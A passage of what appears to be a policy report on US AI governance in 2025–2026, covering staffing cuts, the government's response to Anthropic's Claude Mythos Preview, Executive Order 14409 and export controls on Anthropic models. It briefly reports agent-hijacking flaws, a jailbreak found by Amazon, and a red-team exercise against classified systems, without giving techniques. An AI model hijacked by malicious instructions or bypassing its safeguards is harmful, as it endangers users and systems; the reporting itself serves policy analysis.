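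In 2023, coordination between agencies could stop a chip export that one department supported. According to an unnamed person who spoke to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, and three other agencies and the White House overruled it. A former State Department official told the same magazine that in 2025 a few people, chiefly Lutnick and Sacks, were making AI policy. Curlee writes that the White House chief of staff's office suspended the regular meetings of departmental experts within weeks of the inauguration, and that nobody could restart them without the approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser.

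Without those meetings, disagreements about basic facts could go unresolved. In August 2025 Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export, although Trump's Commerce Department had made a similar claim to Congress two months earlier. A technology directorate would normally have made Sacks and the department compare their figures before either went to the president.

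### Sacks and the science office

Trump named Sacks as his AI and crypto adviser on 5 December 2024, Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*. Sacks was a "special government employee", a status that let him keep his private career but limited him to 130 days of service. He did not serve them consecutively, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. The limit averages about two days a week over the fourteen months he held the post. He and his investment firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings because of the appointment, according to a government ethics memo cited by Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*.

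On 26 March 2026 Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee was over. Reuters noted that he had called earlier that month for the United States to get out of its war with Iran, a rare public disagreement with Trump, but did not say that this was why he left. He became co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but does not run policy. Trump had still not replaced him in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

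No one with a different view came in when he left. Sriram Krishnan, who had helped him shape the administration's policy, stayed until the summer. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which relies largely on anonymous sources, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had worked with both men and was continuing their work in the White House.

Kratsios ran the White House science office throughout. Lynne Parker, who had founded the government's national AI office in Trump's first term, worked with him from January 2025 until she left that August. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the AI Action Plan, left the same month (FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reported both departures). The White House lost technical knowledge when Ball left, but he did not advocate strict chip controls. He told The Wire China that their real purpose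 was economic competition, and that the Chinese army would use AI whether or not China could buy the H20.

### The export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security lost some of its most experienced people first. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) named Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on goods with both civilian and military uses, and Eileen Albanese, who had directed its office of national security controls. A third senior official, Karen NiesVogel, had long planned to retire. The Wire China reported that by September 2025 the bureau had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. A Bloomberg article, reprinted by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, put turnover at nearly 20 per cent and the fall in processed licences at about 25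 per cent. The two staffing figures probably cover different groups and periods.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, added to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* relays what more than 20 unnamed people told Bloomberg, including that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. Three other people told The Wire China that he had little access to Lutnick, his superior. The magazine also reported that the administration drew up its controls on chip-design software in May 2025 without the bureau's staff.

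These problems held up sales that the president wanted. Trump's officials agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, but weeks later the bureau had not issued any licences, according to unnamed sources in a report carried by Marine Link. An official, also unnamed, called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. A shortage of licensing officers therefore kept chips from China for a while, though nobody in charge had intended it.

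In January 2026 the administration pushed out two senior officials from the bureau's technology supply-chain office, which can ban Chinese or Russian products from the American market. Sherman (2026) points out in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* that the office's powers could extend to AI models. The office had used them only twice, against the Russian security firm Kaspersky and against Chinese and Russian technology in cars.

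### Cyber and intelligence agencies

Biden had picked the National Security Agency to run the secret cyber tests. The agency lost its director, Timothy Haugh, and his deputy, Wendy Noble, in April 2025, within days of Feith's departure. The Hill reported that Noble took a job at the Pentagon. The agency kept its technical capacity, and in April 2026 it was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

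The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals, utilities and other organisations defend their networks, lost about a third of its staff during 2025. Sherman, a former Justice Department official who opposes the cuts, writes that they "devastated" the agency. Some cyber policy moved to Miller's homeland security staff, according to Curlee. Sean Cairncross became national cyber director in August 2025.

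Intelligence about foreign AI programmes had a narrower route to Trump than the organisation chart suggests. In *Intelligence official Amaryllis Fox Kennedy, a Gabbard ally, leaves two jobs*, Strobel and Nakashima (2026) judged that John Ratcliffe's CIA had the most influence of the spy agencies, and that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had not been central to major decisions. Her office produces the annual threat assessment that Biden's officials cited to justify the AI Diffusion Rule.

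### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. In June, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's tests had always been voluntary for companies. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center, described it as industry's main point of contact in the government. Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

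He was largely right about the testing. CAISI's scientists continued it through a change of president and changes to the centre's name and stated purpose. In 2025 they found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In September they published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which they found much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American ones. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies whose models the centre tests.

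CAISI had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department changed its mind while Burns was still being hired. The Hill later reported, and PYMNTS repeated, that the White House forced him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. Either way, the department turned away someone with inside knowledge of frontier models in the month when Mythos made that knowledge most useful.

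Fall, who had come from the research organisation MITRE, resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason, though an official said it had meant his appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, took over temporarily. Some members of Congress had wanted more stability, and a June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have given the department three months to appoint a qualified director.

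### Whether staffing decided attention

No published account documents a warning about AI that failed to get through because there was nobody to receive it. Such cases should exist if missing staff explained the administration's priorities. The closest example is from the week of DeepSeek's R1. Curlee recalls that after the dismissals of 22 January, departments could not work out whom to contact at the White House, and some new appointees waited days or weeks for access to sensitive intelligence. Within a week the NSC was reviewing what R1 meant, though the loss of 160 people is unlikely to have helped the review.

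In the best-documented dispute, over the H20, the twenty specialists who opposed the sale put their objections to Lutnick in writing, but the administration went ahead. Jensen Huang had already made his case to Trump in person. Asked in August about a better chip for China, Trump said of Huang, "I think he's coming to see me again about that." A fully staffed technology directorate could have presented the opposing case to Trump, but it could not have stopped Huang from meeting him.

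The timing of the H20 decisions doesn't settle the matter either. The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement on 9 April 2025, about a week after Feith lost his job, so his departure did not prevent a strict measure, though he may have helped to prepare it. The reversal came in July, after the May cuts. This could mean that specialists had been preventing looser controls, or that the president wanted a trade deal with China and would have overruled them anyway.

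Supporters of a smaller NSC argued that it would serve the president better. NPR reported that Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought about 60 policy staff would be enough. Robert Greenway, who ran the NSC's Middle East directorate in that term, told The Daily Signal (*Inside Trump’s Shake-Up of the National Security Council*) that presidents are entitled to loyal staff and that the NSC's had not always been loyal. The State Department said that closing its technology office had streamlined decisions. Even Curlee reports, from unnamed White House sources, that Miller's homeland security staff ran "like clockwork" while the NSC struggled.

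Miller's success supports the argument that the president's preferences mattered more than staff numbers. His office worked on immigration, which Trump cared about intensely, and it grew while the rest of the NSC shrank. Staff numbers therefore partly reflected the president's priorities and were not a wholly separate explanation. The claim that small staffs act faster holds for announcements, such as the decision to allow H20 sales, but the required licences took much longer.

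### Who held which post in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, twelve days after Sacks stepped down.

| Post | Holder on 7 April 2026 | State of the office |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio (acting) | Also secretary of state; fewer than 50 policy staff at the last count, in June 2025 |
| NSC senior director for technology | None | Directorate closed in 2025; a supply-chain team replaced it |
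| Homeland security adviser | Stephen Miller | Staff had grown; its work included cyber policy |
| White House AI and crypto adviser | Vacant | Sriram Krishnan and Ryan Baasch still worked on AI policy |
| Director of the White House science office | Michael Kratsios | Lynne Parker and Dean Ball had left in August 2025 |
| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross | In post since August 2025 |
| Commerce secretary | Howard Lutnick | Responsible for both export controls and CAISI |
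| Under secretary for industry and security | Jeffrey Kessler | Short of licensing staff, with approvals taking months |
| Director of NIST | No confirmed director | The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman on 18 May |
| Director of CAISI | No settled director | Commerce chose Collin Burns, then had replaced him with Chris Fall by 23 April |
| CIA director | John Ratcliffe | The most influential spy agency, in Strobel and Nakashima's judgement |
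| Director of national intelligence | Tulsi Gabbard | Not central to major decisions, by the same account |

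## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview divides the White House

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump had not replaced David Sacks as his AI and crypto adviser, and the NSC had no technology directorate. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took on much of the response, although his department does not oversee the testing of AI models. Over the next two months, he and other officials argued about how dangerous the model was, who should deal with it, and whether the government should examine such models before release.

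### What officials heard about the model

Anthropic said Mythos could exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Officials could check this claim against results from the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World (2026). Cloudflare, which runs and protects much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic said the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months (TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*).

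These figures come from defenders examining their own software, and Anthropic added them up. They are good evidence that Mythos finds flaws quickly, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with it, because an intruder also has to get into a network and avoid notice.

UK AISI, which had less reason than Anthropic or its partners to exaggerate, judged Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before (The Next Web, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late May the institute had also found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable. A second American company had therefore nearly caught up within about six weeks, so restricting Mythos alone could not keep the capability scarce for long.

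More than 100 security specialists made a similar point in a letter to the administration in June. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open ones, for security work. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down how unusual Mythos was, but the British result for GPT-5.5 supports their claim.

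### What General Rudd told Senator Warner

Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most alarming claim about Mythos. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, as his source. The Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing* (2026) describes the hearing, which was on affordability, innovation and national security.

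After *The Economist* quoted the remark, social media users soon wrongly claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* explains that no outsider had broken in and that Warner was describing a "red-team" exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.

It is less clear whether Mythos broke into anything during the exercise. An American official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (KIRO 7 carries the report as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and on "very particular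 conditions". A Hacker News user later posted what appears to be an update from the magazine, in which an American official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, though Rudd had spoken of hours and not weeks. The NSA declined to comment.

Warner's account is based on a private conversation and the corrections on statements from anonymous officials. In both versions, Mythos helped government testers find weaknesses in highly sensitive systems within hours. That would worry any official responsible for such systems, even if "broke into" and "almost all" are exaggerations. It is weaker evidence of what foreign hackers could do, because they may lack the testers' access and knowledge.

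Warner wanted to persuade Congress to require testing before release. Trump had signed an order making such testing voluntary nine days before the senator's remark, so the remark cannot have influenced the order. Trump's advisers may have known of the exercise before he signed, but the Associated Press report does not say when it took place.

### Bessent, the banks and the Pentagon's blacklist

Senior officials first treated Mythos as a danger to banks. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting to work out what the model meant for them, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Vice President Vance held a call with technology executives. On 17 April officials met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Four days later Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, told senators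 that the Federal Reserve should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026).

Amodei was an awkward guest because the administration was in a legal fight with his company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*). The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. By early May, one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was trying to get Mythos to more agencies (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New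 frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen communication with Anthropic. She did not usually deal with AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial sector, Axios reported.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. Officials cited national security and worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government, though the company denied it would run short. Expanding access would have helped more defenders fix their software, but it would also have given intruders more accounts to hijack. Kahn called the arrangement "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. This was the administration's strictest step that spring to limit the spread of a dangerous capability, and it was not based on any published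 rule. Officials examined OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 much less closely, so it is hard to tell how much of their opposition came from fear of proliferation and how much from their quarrel with Anthropic.

### Hassett's drug comparison and other disagreements

Around the start of May, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not have the power to block it. The Commerce Department meanwhile announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that CAISI's staff had to take down the web page about the agreements a few days later and that nobody told them why.

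Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the leading role in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable argument, because CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of hacking. Commerce could answer that CAISI had been testing models for two years and already had the companies' agreement.

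Shortly before Trump's summit in Beijing in May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective, so Hassett was describing a licensing system. Wiles replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", and Sacks also played down the idea. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

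Sacks acknowledged the danger, telling Fox Business that Chinese models and others would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, so the country had to "harden our systems" now. This is close to Toner's argument about using the time before a capability spreads, and it is a serious case for working on defence. But testing American models first could still help, because a government that knows which vulnerabilities a new model can find has a better idea of which systems to repair in those six months.

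Bessent also fell out with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office would normally have led on a threat of this kind. According to the anonymous officials in Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure, and the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Cairncross believed the Treasury was too involved. Bessent wanted faster action even though he was not known as an advocate of AI regulation. A White House spokesperson later said the two were working closely together.

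### The signing cancelled on 21 May

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it, and "derailed it". According to Kahn, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, made similar calls.

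Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump by phone that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice and slow American companies, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to harm America's lead over China. An anonymous source said that Trump "just hates regulation".

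Industry was divided over the order, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. Trump's supporters were divided too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had just signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing. Many other polls also found that the public wanted AI regulation.

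Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, and argued that cancelling it would leave officials to make arrangements in private with no stable rules. Frazier had earlier helped propose a similar testing period, so he was defending his own idea. But the dispute over Mythos access supports their argument, because the White House had already restricted a company's product without any order.

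The cancellation is also the clearest evidence from these months that personal access to Trump mattered. Officials from several departments had negotiated the text for weeks and briefed the companies. A man who had left his White House post eight weeks earlier stopped it with one call, perhaps with help from two other callers. Bessent's side no longer had a settled process for answering him before Trump decided.

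### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then concedes that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations".

Section 2, the longest part of the order, concerns defence. It gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to strengthen their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), already short of staff, had the same 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This is probably the most useful clause in the order for a hospital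 facing a gang with a model that can find software flaws, but the order provides no new money for it.

The same section required Bessent to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry within 30 days. If 50 companies search the same software with similar models, they will find many of the same flaws, and the software's makers may receive thousands of reports at once. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws were real, and decide which repairs should come first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget.

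Under Section 3, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. Any model that reaches a certain score is a "covered frontier model". The order does not state the score, and it leaves the decision to the director of the NSA after consultation with Cairncross and others. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, show it to the government, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. They finished it in August.

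Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It could ask the NSA whether the model is covered and, if so, let the government examine it from 1 September. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release, although news reports often described it as the 30 days before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so the company could offer the government a week. It could also refuse to take part, and the order would not stop it from releasing the model on 1 November, whatever testers found. Under a further clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or prior approval.

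The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. That was a lot to ask in 2026, when the typical gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days, by one tracker's count in R&D World. A laboratory that gave the full 90 days would often have had a second model ready before the government finished with the first. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, pointed to a three-month period in which companies had released six models. The cut to 30 days addressed this problem but gave testers less time with the models most likely to surprise them.

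Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crime, and it will do little about hackers in countries that won't extradite them.

SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) called the signed order narrower than the draft. Bessent disputed this the next day when Warner questioned him in the Senate, and said the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). Both were partly right, since according to CSIS the two texts were largely similar apart from the number of days in one period, and the draft had contained the same clause against licensing. Sacks had delayed the order by 12 days and shortened that period, but he had not removed the voluntary vetting he had warned Trump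 about.

Trump's order improves on Biden's 2023 order in one respect, which is that it tests what a model can do. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed a dangerous model trained with fewer, whereas a capability test would catch it. But developers submit models voluntarily under Trump's order, and a Chinese company has no reason to do so. Biden's order also required reports and covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, while Trump's tests only a model's ability to attack computers.

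### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a companion document on the government's own use of AI. It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and set out four aims: adopting AI faster, adapting commercial models to government work, ensuring they are reliable, and holding commanders accountable for lawful use. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), officials said Biden's version had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a shift from careful governance to speed. Both overstate the contrast, since Biden had also ordered agencies to buy frontier models much faster.

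One passage plainly reflects the dispute with Anthropic, although it names no company. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing intelligence about threats, which could let agencies keep using a blacklisted company's best model.

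The passage most relevant to proliferation covers theft and distillation. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA had 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. Officials could share intelligence and help vet staff and secure data centres. Biden had asked for recommendations on threats to AI developers by January 2025. The new deadline fell in early October 2026, more than 20 months later. Trump also told the intelligence agencies to prioritise studying foreign AI, and ordered work on a "strategic reserve" of outside AI specialists the government could call on, which makes sense because it had just lost so many of its own.

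The memorandum addresses loss of control only through an engineering requirement that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Much as in the AI Action Plan of 2025, the concern is that an unreliable system would fail its users.

### How far Mythos changed minds

Platformer, a technology newsletter, argued in May, before Trump cancelled the signing, that Mythos had forced the administration to take seriously fears it had mocked a year earlier. Its writer, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, recalled Sacks's attacks on a "doomer industrial complex" and Michael Kratsios's complaint that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Klare (2026), writing after both June directives in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still judged that they signalled "a more cautious, custodial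 stance".

CSIS concluded that worry about Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach of the administration". It pointed out that five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS also found it significant that technology executives could delay a presidential order. The law firm Skadden, however, advised clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, which is what Sacks had told Trump.

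CSIS is right about the order, but an order is a poor measure of what each official believed. Several people changed what they said or did while staying in the same job. Bessent, who had had little to do with AI safety, began pressing colleagues to hurry. Wiles took up a subject she had usually left to others, though she still rejected anything resembling drug approval. Howard Lutnick had promised innovators in 2025 that safety standards would no longer limit them, but his department was now signing up more companies for tests. Vance was asking technology executives about a danger he had recently told Europeans not to dwell on. Hassett changed his position the most, but retreated within days.

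Trump's views are harder to judge. He revoked Biden's testing requirements in January 2025 and signed a voluntary version 16 months later, after refusing to sign a similar one in May. His position had changed, but the reason he gave for refusing was the fear of losing the lead over China that had guided him all along. Sacks came to accept that AI-assisted hacking was a near-term danger but still opposed having the government vet models.

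Mythos is good evidence for the explanation from events, because these officials responded within weeks, without a change of president or party. The measures they chose also fit Kingdon's account, since CAISI was already testing models and outside specialists had proposed giving the government an early look. Mythos was an unusual focusing event because nobody had been hurt. Officials were reacting to a company's description of its own product, soon backed by British tests and the partners' results. Sullivan had doubted that warnings and demonstrations would be enough to persuade Congress to act, and Congress did not pass a law, but they were enough to persuade the treasury secretary, who had banks to protect.

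The order's limits better fit the explanation based on interests. It gives firm instructions to government agencies but makes participation voluntary for AI companies. CSIS also suspected that politics had outranked expertise, because section 3 gives Wiles a role. This seems overstated, since she is only consulted, through Cairncross, and the NSA decides which models are covered. The clearinghouse is clearer evidence of who had won inside the government, because Bessent leads it and Cairncross is only consulted.

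### Who gained influence in June

By mid-June the people who had designed the 2025 policy were leaving. Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Sriram Krishnan planned to go by the end of the month. Thomas Lind, head of policy under cyber director Cairncross, was also going, which would leave Cairncross with less technical help in a dispute that Axios said had deepened. Ryan Baasch remained to argue for Sacks's approach, but he was a staff member and ranked below the cabinet secretaries involved.

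Bessent's standing rose partly because companies trusted him. One of Axios's anonymous sources called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who had been openly disdainful of Anthropic. Lutnick had been out of favour for going off message on television and for his weak grasp of his department's powers, but by the G7 summit that month he was standing beside Trump and leading talks on foreign access to advanced models.

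Sacks's influence had depended on his access to Trump. Bessent and Lutnick ran departments, and Lutnick's could legally control exports without a company's consent. He used that power against Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after Trump had signed an order promising that nothing in its framework would become a licensing requirement.

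## June 2026: export controls on two AI models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had filters meant to block requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person used either version. The White House had privately pressured Anthropic that spring, but the American government had never before formally restricted access to a frontier model.

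### From an Amazon test to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon had told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy rang Bessent that day and added that he was worried about every leading company's models.

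The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It covered exports and transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026) and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

By 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Mythos 5 had only a small number of known customers, but those organisations employ foreigners, as does Anthropic. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was among the Mythos 5 users affected.

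### The law Lutnick used

The Commerce Department has mostly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is section 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald,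 2026).

Lutnick's order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle asks Fable 5 to repair a website, then on Lutnick's reading Anthropic has exported the model to Canada, even though it stayed on the company's servers. A colleague with a green card could make the same request without triggering the rule, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

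The military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence services would do with the models. One argument for a wide ban is that a Russian officer can open an account in Cyprus under someone else's name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

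### The dispute over access as export

The department told companies in formal opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export unless the user received the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that many members thought it had none. But legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, so the department's opinions are better evidence of its existing powers.

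The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the Canadian in Seattle receives no technology, because she sees only an answer to her question and never the model's weights, design or code. The department itself explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not "release" a technology.

The department's best reply is that access to the models makes distillation possible, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of it. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can hardly read. A patient engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison works well for one woman with a broken website but is weaker for a laboratory running thousands of accounts. That weakness would justify limiting bulk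 use, but not banning every foreigner.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers what else the department might be controlling. He writes that the weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

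He also suggests that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyber attack might qualify, and giving it to a user plainly releases it to her. The objection in the *Harvard Law Review* is that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Even on Rozenshtein's theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

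Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible, but he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate reason for the suit. Mayer Brown noted that the department could instead publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models the department was concerned about.

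### Eighteen days

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by 14 June and met officials almost daily, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 17 June Trump and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended the same discussion at the G7 summit in France, where Sam Altman of OpenAI sat beside Trump.

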